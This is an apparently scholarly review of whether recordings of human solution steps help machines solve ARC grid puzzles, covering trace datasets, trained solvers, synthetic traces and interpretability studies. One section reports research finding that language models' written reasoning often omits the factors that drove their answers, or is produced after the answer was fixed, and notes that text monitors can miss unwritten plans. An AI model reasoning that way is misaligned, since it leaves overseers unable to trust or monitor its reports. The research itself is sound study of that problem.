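The sceptical case comes from Nisbett and Wilson's review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

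The review also describes an experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to weight one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Many then solved the problem quickly, but most said the idea had simply come to them, and fewer than a third credited the moving cord even when he pressed them.

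Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they give one that would plausibly explain the behaviour, as an onlooker might.

Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how a researcher obtains it. People can report fairly accurately what they are attending to at the moment, because it is already in short-term memory. Saying it aloud may slow them down but need not change how they solve the problem. Reports are less reliable when people have to reconstruct their thoughts later, and asking people to explain their thinking can change it.

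H-ARC participants wrote a description after submitting their first answer but before learning whether it was right, so knowing the result could not influence what they wrote. But the description is still a report after the fact, and participants had little financial incentive to write it carefully. They could earn a one-dollar bonus for solving a randomly chosen puzzle if their description was also adequate, and LeGris and colleagues accepted a single complete sentence relevant to the puzzle.

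The written descriptions are better evidence about the rule a person settled on than about how she found it. Someone who writes "take the smallest rectangle" is probably right that this was her rule. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about the contents of their thinking, and she had to keep the rule in mind to apply it. She is less likely to know why size occurred to her before colour, or how many other ideas she discarded.

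LARC tests a description by having a builder solve the puzzle from it alone. Success shows that the description contained enough information to produce the answer, but not that it contained the general rule. For example, "Copy the magenta square" would lead any builder to the correct answer on the grid above, but would be useless on a grid with different colours.

### What richer recording would add

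Ericsson and Simon's argument most strongly supports thinking aloud, which has become cheaper. In *Scaling up the Think-Aloud Method* (2025), Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues had 640 people talk while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings and mapped the combinations each person had tried, and its coding agreed moderately with that of human readers.

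In ARC, speech of this kind would reveal some of what people think during the long pause before their first edit. It would also come closer to the matched thoughts and actions that Thought Cloning requires, since H-ARC has at most two descriptions per puzzle and none for individual steps. People would still leave things out because much of the work on a grid puzzle is visual. Someone who sees at a glance that a pattern is symmetrical may be unable to say how she saw it.

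Another option is to collect reflections at the moments when people go wrong. *TEC*, a dataset of people solving problems on the web by trial and error, records complete traces over several attempts, with a reflection after each error. It covers 46 people and 58 tasks. The reflections are after-the-fact explanations, so Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to them, but they would help to distinguish a slip of the mouse from a wrong idea, which Kim, Lee and Kim's categories cannot do.

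A better interface would be enough to fill some gaps in the recordings. CogARC's online experiment put the examples and the editing grid on separate screens, so the log records when people went back to check an example, as someone might after finding that a rule did not work. Kim and colleagues propose a tool that lets a person pick up a colour directly from any grid, which would record where the colour came from. Both designs turn something people would otherwise do with their eyes into an action that can be recorded. But they also change the task slightly, since a person who has to switch screens to see the examples may try harder to memorise them.

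Changing the puzzles may reveal more than any of this. H-ARC used only one test grid per puzzle, even where ARC supplies several. After someone solves 23b5c85d, a researcher could show her another test grid in which the smallest rectangle is not in the rarest colour. If she copies the smallest one, she was going by size or something close to it, and if she copies the one in the rarest colour, she was going by colour. Her choice would separate two of the four reasons without her having to explain it, and a rectangle lying on top of another could test for the third.

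The researcher could give the same grid to a model that had learnt from her traces, to see whether the model picked up her rule or only her moves. But the method requires researchers to list rival rules in advance, and people's shared errors in CogARC suggest that researchers will not always think of the rules people use.

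## Does training on traces help with unseen puzzles?

Papers on human traces tend to use "generalisation" both for solving new variants of a trained puzzle and for solving puzzles with unseen rules. Models can also be tested on a different benchmark, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, where both the rule and the kind of problem change. Nearly all the results from human traces are for new variants. The one substantial result on unseen rules, from July 2026, used synthetic traces.

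These tests also require different things of a model's design. For new variants, the model can store the rule in its parameters and predict the output from the test grid alone, ŷ = g(x). For an unseen rule, the only information about the rule is in the puzzle's example pairs, D, so the model must either take them as input, ŷ = f(D, x), or train on them during the test. Without them, it can solve the puzzle only by luck, however good its training data.

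### One model per puzzle

Park, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the ARC Puzzle*, trained a Decision Transformer on traces from O2ARC, the web interface that later produced ARCTraj. A Decision Transformer treats solving a problem as continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text. For one trace the sequence is

r₀, s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, …

where s_t is the grid at step t, a_t is the action, and r_t is the return-to-go, which normally means the reward the solver can still expect to earn. Behaviour cloning leaves r_t out. With it, the model can learn which actions go with high rewards and which with low ones, and a user can then ask for good play by starting the sequence with a high value.

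Park and colleagues defined the return-to-go differently. It rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps, so in a four-action solution it is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1. They trained only on solutions they had selected as expert ones, so this number can't separate good solutions from bad and instead shows how far along a solution is.

The model has to predict the next grid as well as the next action. The training loss adds up the errors on all three parts of the sequence:

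Σ CE(s_t, ŝ_t) + CE(a_t, â_t) + MSE(r_t, r̂_t)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong category, and MSE is mean squared error. Park and colleagues found that the model often chose the right action but drew the resulting grid wrongly. Many of its failures were therefore errors in predicting what a button does, which the O2ARC editor could have computed exactly.

Park and colleagues produced their 40,000 training examples from only 12 to 40 human solutions. For each of four puzzles, they kept between 3 and 10 solutions, after rejecting those that were too long, recoloured cells by hand or returned to an earlier grid. They then replayed each solution on randomly generated grids until they had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test items per puzzle. Three of the four puzzles came from Mini-ARC, a separate collection with five-by-five grids, so they do not appear in ARCTraj.

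Replaying a trace works better on some puzzles than others. A trace that flips a grid along its diagonal with a rotation and a reflection works on any grid. In 23b5c85d, the smallest-rectangle puzzle, the rectangle to copy is in a different place in each grid, so a person's clicks from one grid would usually select the wrong cells on another.

The table gives accuracy on the new variants. "Objects" means that the model also received a map of which cells belong together.

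| Puzzle | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning + objects | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer + objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal flip | not given | 72.4% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Tetris (objects fall) | 80.9% | 91.3% | 71.5% | 83.8% |
| Gravity (objects attach to another object) | 50.0% | 59.2% | 46.7% | 59.0% |
| Stretch (an object moves up and extends) | 64.4% | 79.3% | 70.0% | 86.4% |

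With object information, the Decision Transformer did better than behaviour cloning on two puzzles, worse on one and about the same on the other. The progress bar seems to help only sometimes.

The object map helped every time, by an average of 13.6 points for the Decision Transformer. An algorithm, not people, produced the map by grouping touching cells of the same colour and separating touching cells of different colours. Park and colleagues report that accuracy seemed to improve even when the algorithm picked out the wrong objects.

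They also trained a transformer without any trace information on three of the puzzles, and it solved none of the test items. This looks like strong evidence that steps help with new variants, but the comparison model may have been too weak to show much. Its failure on the diagonal flip is suspicious because that puzzle only rearranges 25 cells in a fixed way, which a network with thousands of examples ought to learn.

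Each of these models receives one starting grid, without the puzzle's example pairs, and applies the single rule it trained on. Park and colleagues acknowledge that using one model per puzzle is a poor fit for open-ended problems, and suggest adding a classifier that identifies a puzzle and sends it to the right model. This would help only if one of the models had already learned the puzzle's rule.

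### What intention labels added

Kim, Lee and Kim extended this Decision Transformer with intention labels, which mark each action with the two popular grids before and after it. They encoded each label as an integer and added an output that predicts it, with its own loss term. No labels are available at test time, so the model has to infer the intention.

Four versions of the model all received object information and differed only in their labels:

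| Labels in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.59% |
| The same dummy label for every action | 84.12% |
| Random labels from unrelated puzzles | 1.10% |
| Labels inferred from popular grids | 89.44% |

The inferred labels raised accuracy by 5.85 points over no labels and by 5.32 over the dummy model, which is the better comparison because it has the same extra output and loss term. The gain removes about a third of the errors. Without object information, the labels lowered accuracy. Kim, Lee and Kim conclude that a model needs a usable representation of objects before it can benefit from intentions.

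They take the collapse with random labels as evidence that labels must match human behaviour. I think it shows only that wrong labels do a lot of damage. The model would not have lost 82 points if it could have ignored the noise, as it apparently ignored the dummy. Its other predictions must have depended on the label, but that would be true of any informative label, whatever its source.

To isolate the human contribution, a study could compare human-derived labels with correct labels that do not come from people, such as stage numbers that a program assigns to each solution. If the training examples replay a few solutions on thousands of grids, as Park and colleagues' did, the label "between popular grid A and popular grid C" may give the model little information beyond which stage it has reached, so a stage number might produce the same gain.

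As far as the published account shows, the experiment also tested only new variants. The accuracy is an average over four test sets of 2,000 "augmented" puzzles each, which matches Park and colleagues' four puzzles with 2,000 generated test items each. Kim, Lee and Kim do not name the puzzles behind the four sets or say that any rule was new, and the model still does not take example pairs as input. They had suggested that earlier models generalised poorly to unseen puzzles because the traces misrepresented what people intended. Their result is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

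### The other systems in the ARCTraj summary

Kim and colleagues list five kinds of solver in a summary table and present them as uses of ARCTraj. Several of the success rates are 90% or higher, but the rates were measured under very different conditions.

| System | Listed success rate | Training data | Puzzles | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in ARCLE | 55–70% | The agent's own practice, with the answer visible | Grids up to five by five | Reproducing a visible target |
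| World model | 38–100% | The agent's own practice, with rewards | 4 | New variants, including other grid sizes |
| Decision Transformer | 59–90% | A few human traces per puzzle, replayed on random grids | 4 | New variants |
| Diffusion | 77–92% | Human traces | Not stated | Not stated |
| GFlowNet | 10–100% | Human traces | Not stated | Not stated |

The Decision Transformer's range comes from Park and colleagues' results with object information, which run from 59.0% on gravity to 90.0% on diagonal flip. It doesn't measure performance on puzzles the models had never seen.

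#### PPO in ARCLE

Kim and colleagues report that ARCLE's agents learn to copy human actions from ARCTraj before they train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that changes an agent's behaviour in small steps.

*ARCLE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes no human demonstrations in its benchmark experiments. The agent had to turn one small grid into another, and it could only paint rectangles in one of ten colours. It could see the correct answer throughout, so it never had to infer a rule. At each step, it lost points in proportion to the share of cells that were still wrong.

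Plain PPO learnt nothing when the starting and target grids were random. Lee, Kim and colleagues then made the agent predict the previous reward, the next reward and the next grid as side tasks, and in three of four runs it succeeded more than 95% of the time. They call the work a preliminary step towards unseen puzzles, and suggest that solving those may require other methods, such as training an agent to learn new tasks quickly.

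Their account does explain why human traces might help such an agent. A five-by-five grid contains 225 possible rectangles, so with ten colours there are 2,250 possible actions at each step. On a 30-by-30 grid, the largest that ARC allows, there are about 2.2 million. An agent that earns a reward only for a perfect grid could practise for a very long time without earning one, and a recording of someone who succeeded would give it a place to start. This is reason to expect faster learning on a given puzzle, but it doesn't show whether the agent would learn anything useful for the next one.

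#### The world model

*Enhancing Analogical Reasoning in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Model-Based RL* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so that an agent can practise on the predictions. The study allowed five actions: two rotations of the whole grid, two reflections of it, and submitting the answer. Only 7 of ARC's 400 training puzzles can be solved with these actions, and the study used four of them.

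Kim and colleagues say that this world model was trained on ARCTraj's recordings, but Lee, Sim and colleagues describe agents that gathered their own experience. The agents learnt from a reward of 1,000 for submitting the correct grid, plus 1 for reaching it. Their "demos" are 1,000 extra input-output pairs per puzzle, with no steps in between. Lee, Sim and colleagues say one advantage of reinforcement learning is that an agent can produce its own data when good data is scarce. They also note that Park and colleagues' work on human solutions reported no results on untrained puzzles.

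DreamerV3 reached 100% on diagonal flips of three-by-three grids but only about 40% when the grid size varied. PPO stayed at around 20% on both. DreamerV3's 40% may not reflect any understanding. A square grid has eight possible orientations and the agent could submit three answers per attempt, so guessing three different ones would succeed 37.5% of the time.

In the most interesting result, an agent that had first mastered three-by-three flips got close to 100% on flips of varying size, compared with about 40% for an agent that started fresh. In the other direction, training first on varying sizes reduced the three-by-three score from 100% to about 40%. These are separate puzzles in ARC, but they have the same rule, and the agent practised for another 50,000 steps on the second one before its final score. The result is therefore useful evidence about new variants of a puzzle, but it did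 not depend on human traces.

#### Diffusion and GFlowNet

Kim and colleagues report that the remaining two systems did learn from people. The diffusion method compresses recorded action sequences into a continuous space where similar operations lie close together. It then generates new sequences in that space by refining noise, while a second component steers it towards sequences likely to earn a reward.

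The listed rate of 77–92% has the highest lower bound in the table, but Kim and colleagues do not say how many puzzles it covers. They cite the underlying paper under a title that begins "When Prior-Based Proposal Fails under Mixed-Quality Data" and describes the work as a diagnostic case study. Human traces are also of mixed quality, so the title is at least a reason not to treat the work as a success story.

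A GFlowNet learns to generate solutions with probabilities proportional to their reward, P(τ) ∝ R(τ), where τ is a sequence of actions. If two routes lead to the correct grid and earn the same reward, the trained system should use each equally often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may settle on one. Human traces serve as examples of high-reward routes. Kim and colleagues list the system's goal as augmentation, which means producing more solutions to train on. The system's range of 10–100% suggests that it works very well on some puzzles and hardly at all on others.

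#### Two claims about the gains

Kim and colleagues write that Decision Transformers with intention cues gain 6 to 8 points over models that use demonstrations alone. Kim, Lee and Kim published an average gain of 5.85 points, slightly below that range, although gains on individual puzzles may fall within it. They measured this gain against a baseline that had object information as well as demonstrations, and adding intentions to a model without object information made it worse.

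Kim and colleagues also claim that GFlowNets given cues about where people select cells produce 14% more diverse solutions. They do not explain how they measured diversity. More varied solutions could be valuable as training data, but a system can find many solutions to a puzzle it knows and still be unable to solve a new one.

Kim and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss limitations, and say of the systems in their summary that "none achieve human-level reasoning on unseen ARC tasks". The three systems whose experiments are described in detail were not tested on unseen puzzles, though the quotation could suggest that they were and did worse than people. Elsewhere, they say that the world model and the intention labels improve results on unseen puzzles, but neither set of experiments tested that.

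### Synthetic steps and unseen rules

In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on solution steps helps with puzzles that have unseen rules. They judged human traces too scarce and generated traces instead.

Liu and colleagues began with programs that other researchers had written for ARC's training puzzles, which can generate unlimited new grids with correct answers. Running such a program doesn't give usable steps, because it may make several changes at once or skip an important stage. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite the programs as sequences of single actions. Software checked that each rewritten program still produced the original answers, and people reviewed samples of the steps to confirm that each was one meaningful action.

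The result is a chain of grids from the input to the answer, x = T₀ → T₁ → … → T_K = y, in which every step moves towards the answer. For c0f76784, the hollow-squares puzzle, the chain might fill the small squares, then the medium, then the large. Of 400,000 training examples for ARC-AGI-1, 270,854 have such a chain, about 25 times the number of traces in ARCTraj.

#### Matching steps to a network's loops

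Like the small recursive network USRL, TraceViT refines a draft grid over N passes through the same network. HRM and TRM, earlier networks of this kind, learnt only from the correct final answer. TraceViT also learns from the chain, but if the chain has three steps and the network makes six passes, for example, it isn't clear which pass should produce which grid.

Liu and colleagues leave this open and require only that the drafts follow the chain in order. They first compute how badly the draft after pass t matches chain grid k:

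C(t, k) = −(1/|Ω_k|) Σ log p_t(i, T_k(i))

Here p_t(i, T_k(i)) is the probability that the draft gives cell i its colour in chain grid k, and the sum runs over the |Ω_k| cells of that grid. An alignment assigns a chain grid to every pass. It may stay on the same grid or move to the next one, may not go back, and must end at the answer. With six passes and three steps there are 20 such alignments, since three of the six passes have to be the ones that move forward. Training takes all 20 into account and gives the most weight to those with the lowest total mismatch:

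F = −γ log Σ exp(−A/γ)

A is the total mismatch of one alignment, and γ controls how strongly the best alignments dominate. The alignment lets the network spend four passes on a difficult step and one on each easy step. Changed cells count for more than unchanged ones because half of the steps change fewer than 8% of the cells, so a network could otherwise do well by copying the previous grid.

Liu and colleagues also gave the network two extra sources of information, which they call grounding. Before every pass, it receives a compressed summary of the puzzle's example pairs and a running summary of the objects in its current draft. They argue that without grounding, the network's internal state has to store both the puzzle and the draft, so pushing it towards an intermediate grid could erase information about the rule.

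#### What the scores show

With two attempts per test grid, TraceViT scored 67.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24.3% on ARC-AGI-2, on evaluation puzzles whose rules do not occur in training. It beat USRL on ARC-AGI-1 but scored far below the largest language models there, and far below the 2026 competition winner on ARC-AGI-2.

Liu and colleagues built a separate set of 877,962 training examples for ARC-AGI-2, from 891 puzzles, so the ARC-AGI-2 score isn't quite a test on a different benchmark from the one used in training. Nobody has yet shown that training a model on steps from one benchmark, whether the traces are human or synthetic, improves its performance on another.

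The total score also doesn't show how much the steps contributed, so Liu and colleagues trained versions of the network on ARC-AGI-1 with and without the chains, and with and without grounding. The chains helped only when the network also had grounding. Similarly, Kim, Lee and Kim found that intention labels helped only when the model had object information. The two systems are very different, and one was tested only on new variants, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But both results suggest that showing a network the right steps helps little if it can't represent what the steps act on.

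The chains also differ from human traces in ways that may matter, because they contain no exploration, backtracking or workarounds for missing buttons. TraceViT's success is evidence for training on clean intermediate steps, but not for training on recordings of people, whose steps are often messy.

### Steps that the environment can label

A further experiment used neither people nor ARC. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small grid-worlds where they had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects combine to make a new one. The agents earned a reward only on reaching the goal. Alongside its normal training with PPO, each agent had to predict a short text about its own situation:

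- its position and the direction it faces
- the goal and the current subgoal
- its last action, and whether that brought it closer to the goal
- what it is carrying

The environment's rules supplied most of the correct text, and the agent's estimate of its prospects was used to judge whether it was getting closer to the goal. The agent never received the text as input. As with intention labels, the method only adds a term to the loss, L = L_PPO + λ·L_text.

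Nasir and colleagues tested the new method on 60 tasks, 15 at each of four difficulty levels. Both it and plain PPO succeeded on the easy tasks. The new method did better on all the medium tasks and 40% of the hard ones, and both failed on the hardest level. In one medium task, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did much worse than those that predicted the full text, while agents that predicted only their position and last action did well. Knowing the goal was apparently not enough for an agent that was unsure of its position.

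This supports the idea that predicting something about the steps helps when rewards are rare, and it shows again that the labels need not come from people. But the agents were scored on the tasks they had practised, and Nasir and colleagues report no test on held-out rules. The work with the Decision Transformer has the same limitation, although Nasir and colleagues used harder tasks and repeated each one with ten random seeds.

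### The missing comparison

No published experiment compares equal numbers of human and synthetic traces on puzzles with unseen rules. The evidence that human traces help comes mostly from new variants of known puzzles, while the evidence on unseen rules comes from synthetic traces. Neither shows whether human traces contain anything that a program could not supply.

The experiment looks feasible with existing data. Researchers could train four copies of the same network on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. One copy would learn from the final answers alone, one from ARCTraj's traces, one from an equal number of synthetic traces, and one from shuffled steps that carry no useful information. They would then test all four on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The network would need to take the example pairs as input and have some way to represent objects, since steps seem to help little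 otherwise.

A comparison using equal numbers of human and synthetic traces would still be unfair. ARCTraj's traces for a puzzle all start from the same test grid, while a program can produce each trace on a different grid, which gives a network much more to learn from. To test whether human steps are better or worse, a study should use synthetic traces that solve the same grids people solved. A second comparison could place no limit on the number of synthetic grids, to measure how much variety helps.

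The scores are also imprecise because the test is small. If a network solves about 60% of 400 puzzles, its score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A gain of 5.85 points, the figure for intention labels, would be less than two standard errors. Comparing the networks puzzle by puzzle and repeating the training several times would help, but a small advantage for either kind of trace would still be easy to miss.

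Human traces are scarce partly because they are expensive to record. Recording as many as TraceViT has chains would take about 3,200 hours at the speed of O2ARC's users, or about 19,500 at that of H-ARC's participants. A well-funded company could pay for that, but it would first want some evidence that human traces are better than those a language model can write quickly.

If synthetic traces matched human ones on unseen rules, there would be little reason to collect more human traces just to raise scores. They might still be worth having if a network trained on them worked in a way people could follow more easily. If human traces did better, the next step would be to find out which part of them helped. It could be the grouping of cells into objects or the order of the steps, both of which a program could probably learn to copy. It could also be the shared mistakes. These might teach a network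 which wrong rules are tempting, and synthetic chains leave them out.

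## Do human-like steps explain what the machine computes?

A network trained on human traces could solve the smallest-rectangle puzzle, 23b5c85d, with moves that any O2ARC user would recognise, yet choose the rectangle by its colour instead of its size. Imitation training constrains the network's moves but not the internal computation that produces them. The steps will look human, but whether they explain the answer depends on how the network uses them.

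### Three ways steps can relate to an answer

- **The steps are the computation.** Each step produces something that the next one needs. In long division on paper, a wrong digit in the second line leads to a wrong result at the bottom.
- **The steps are a by-product.** The system produces them alongside the answer, but would give the same answer without them. Nasir and colleagues' grid-world agents learnt to predict a text about their own situation but never received it as input. Deleting the text after training would not change a single move.
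- **The steps come after the answer.** The system has already settled on an answer and then produces steps that lead to it, like a student who has looked at the back of the book.

The same list of sensible steps could arise in any of these ways, so reading it more carefully doesn't show which one produced it. To find out, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

When an ARC solver works in an editor, its steps are the computation that produces the grid. Each action a_t turns the current grid s_t into the next one, s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t), where E is the editor, and the last grid is the submitted answer. E is ordinary software, so the log records exactly how the grid was produced. This holds only if the editor draws the grids, which it did not do for Park and colleagues' Decision Transformer.

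The choice of action is harder to explain. The policy a_t = π(s_t, D) takes the current grid and the example pairs and outputs an action, but the log doesn't record how it chose that action. In task 23b5c85d, the network has done all the difficult work by the time it selects a rectangle, and the other three moves only turn that selection into the output. Longer solutions reveal more, but the reason for each move is still unrecorded.

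Human traces have the same gap. CogARC's participants seem to have done much of their thinking before the first edit, so their edits record how they built the grid after finding the rule. A network that imitated those edits perfectly would not reproduce how they found it.

How much we can learn from a grid log also depends on the network's memory. If a solver gets only the current grid and the examples as input, any information it carries over from earlier steps has to be visible in the grid. A Decision Transformer gets the whole sequence so far, including the starting grid, so it could compute an answer at the start and keep using it however the grid changes later.

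### The written reasoning of language models

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in language models, which often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The models learn to write this text from human writing, much as a cloned solver learns its moves from human logs.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a multiple-choice version of a common test that uses planted hints. The model first answers a question normally. The experimenters then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, B, a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick. If the model switches to B, the hint is the likely cause, and the experimenters can check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor.

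In 2025, Anthropic used hints to study reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models frequently left out the factors that had driven their answers, and for some types of hint the rate of faithful reasoning was as low as 25%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Other researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, and found that some models fix their answer early and keep writing reasoning afterwards.

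*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to a different argument, which the model writes down and then follows to its answer. The model would be computing its answer through the written steps, even though they omit what prompted them. This seems right, so a low rate of mentioning hints doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. The paper's experiments use three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

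A more direct method is to interfere with the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models that did this in three ways:

- **Cutting the reasoning short.** If the model gives the same answer from half of the text, it did not need the other half.
- **Inserting a mistake.** If a wrong step in the middle leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably does not depend on that step.
- **Paraphrasing.** If the same reasoning in different words leads to a different answer, something other than the meaning was affecting the result.

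Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* suggests that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. One comparison found reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. An ARC solver trained on traces could likewise be faithful on some puzzles and not on others.

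#### Monitorability

Even faithful reasoning may not help someone supervise a model. Monitorability is how well a person or program can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing and why. *Lie to Me* describes research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors, with large differences between model families.

An ARC solver that writes "I selected the green rectangle and copied it" faithfully reports its actions, but a supervisor learns nothing about the rule from that report. Hu and Clune's monitor worked on an agent that wrote down nearly all its plans, but a monitor that reads a model's text can miss plans the model doesn't write down.

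*Lie to Me* mentions an approach that translates reasoning into a symbolic form, which avoids the question of faithfulness for structured tasks but fails where no translation is possible. Grid puzzles suit this approach better than open-ended questions because an action sequence in an ARC editor is already symbolic, and so is a program that turns one grid into another. If a solver wrote "take the rectangle with the fewest cells" as code, and the code produced the answer, the rule would be part of the computation. A supervisor could read the rule and run it on other grids, but would still not know how the network came up with it.

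A rule stated in plain English, like those Beger and colleagues collected, is weaker evidence of what the machine computes than a program that is run to produce the answer, because nothing executes the rule and it could be a by-product of the actual computation.

### What researchers found inside ARC solvers

Several groups have looked inside networks that solve ARC puzzles. The small recursive networks are the most relevant, because they produce a series of draft grids that look like steps. They learnt from grids and not from human traces, so studying them can't show what training on traces would change, but it shows how misleading a series of drafts can be about what a network computes.

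#### Drafts that are not stages

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a draft answer and an internal state, and alternates between updating them. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes a description of this process as letting the model "progressively improve its answer". Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) measured the improvement in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. They took the version of TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification, ran it on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and recorded its answer after each recursion step. It solved 38.25% of the puzzles after one step and 40.5% after four. Steps beyond the number used in training added nothing. The first step therefore produced about 94% of the final score, and the later drafts are mostly small corrections.

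Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the rule for a puzzle is stored outside TRM's drafts, so someone watching the drafts appear would see only the rule's output. TRM gives each puzzle an identification number, and each number has its own learnt list of values, which the network receives along with the grid. When they replaced the correct number with a blank or random one, the score fell from 40% to zero, although the grids and the network were the same. They suggest that the number works as a key that retrieves a stored program for the puzzle, but they did not test this by looking at the stored values.

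Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a related network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one step to the next, as we would expect if it reasoned gradually. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops a little, stays flat for many steps, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. HRM also sometimes failed on puzzles with a single empty cell. Ren and Liu call this guessing, which may be too strong, since a person can also be stuck for a long time and then see the solution. But their results are a good reason not to infer a network's method from average error curves. HRM may behave differently on ARC than on Sudoku.

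#### Information that is present but may not matter

If the drafts do not reveal the method, the internal states might. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) trained linear probes on HRM's states. A linear probe looks for a direction in the space of states along which a state's position predicts some property. On ARC-AGI-2, probes could predict whether a cell's colour would change (97.2% accuracy), whether the cell lay on an object's boundary (82.0%), and which of ten colours it would have in the output (88.6%). Some of these tasks are easy. Many puzzles change only a few cells, so always answering "unchanged" would also score well on the first task.

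A probe shows that information is available, not that the network uses it. To test use, Rodrigues and Kang removed the probe's direction from the state while the network was running:

z ← z − (zᵀw)w

Here w has length 1, so the formula subtracts exactly the part of z that lies along w. On Sudoku and mazes, removing that part did about as little damage as removing random directions. This test was not run on ARC-AGI-2, because the puzzles there vary too much for the result to be easy to interpret.

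They tested all three tasks with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed the 50 most active features and, for comparison, 50 random ones. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Task | Measure | 50 most active features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
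| Mazes | Valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Correct colour cells | +1.27 | +1.28 |

The most active features did not matter measurably more than random ones in any task. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state, though they acknowledge that ranking features by activity may be the wrong way to find the important ones. The ARC-AGI-2 result is the hardest to interpret, because removing features slightly improved the answers. On Sudoku, setting a whole state to zero lowered performance by about 19 points, far more than removing features did, so the states matter even though no small, readable part of them stood out.

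Finding "size" in a trace-trained solver's internal state would therefore not show that it had chosen the rectangle by size. The network might represent size, colour and position, but use only one of them to choose.

#### Traces of objects

One study found something closer to the way people see the puzzles. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the internal state of a single cell and measured how far the disturbance spread. They counted touching cells of the same colour as one object and calculated

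L = (change within the object) / (change in the whole grid)

For updates to the networks' high-level state, L (the share of the effect that stayed within the object) was 0.62 in HRM and 0.75 in TRM, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 expected for random neighbourhoods of the same size. Neither network was trained on recordings of people selecting objects. The sample was only 30 examples per network, and a disturbance that fades with distance would also stay mostly inside a compact shape. Even so, the result suggests that a network can learn from grids alone to treat shapes partly as units, which is one of the main things that ARCTraj's object-level actions are supposed to teach.

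#### A rule that people could read

The clearest account of how a system solves an ARC puzzle internally comes from CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes how the network spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle, looking for the shortest internal code from which it can reconstruct the grids. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.

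In puzzle 272f95fa, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes. The corner boxes stay black, the middle box becomes magenta, and the side boxes become red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. After training, only 4 of the 18 parts of CompressARC's code still held any information. Two of them recorded the positions of the dividing lines. Another paired colours with directions, but it listed each colour under the opposite direction, with blue under "up".

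A person could have written this table, but its readability did not come from human traces. The designers gave the network separate slots for combinations such as colour and direction, and the pressure to keep the code short emptied the slots the network didn't need. There is some evidence that CompressARC relies on the code, since it usually failed to find the answer in repeat runs where one of the code's four parts lost its information. But the table comes from a successful run on a single puzzle, and a network with so many built-in assumptions is easier to read than most.

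#### The part of a rule that actions hide

Mondorf and colleagues found that language models group puzzles by operation. They also checked whether the models group puzzles by how a rule chooses its objects. Their generator builds each rule from a layout, a selector that picks the objects to change, and an action that changes them. In the smallest-rectangle puzzle, "smallest" would be the selector and "extract" the action.

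At the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where grouping by action peaked, grouping by selector reached only 57.7%, against 50% for chance. The gap was larger in VARC, with 86.2% for action and 54.8% for selector. This is unfortunate for interpretability, because a log of moves hides the reason for choosing one object over another, and that reason is also the aspect least visible in how these models arrange puzzles internally. The models may still store it in some form that distances between puzzles do not pick up.

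### Signs that a network shares a human concept

A network that fits human data more closely may still not process a puzzle as people do. For example, the collapse with random intention labels showed that the labels affect the network, but it did not show that the network uses them as a person uses an intention.

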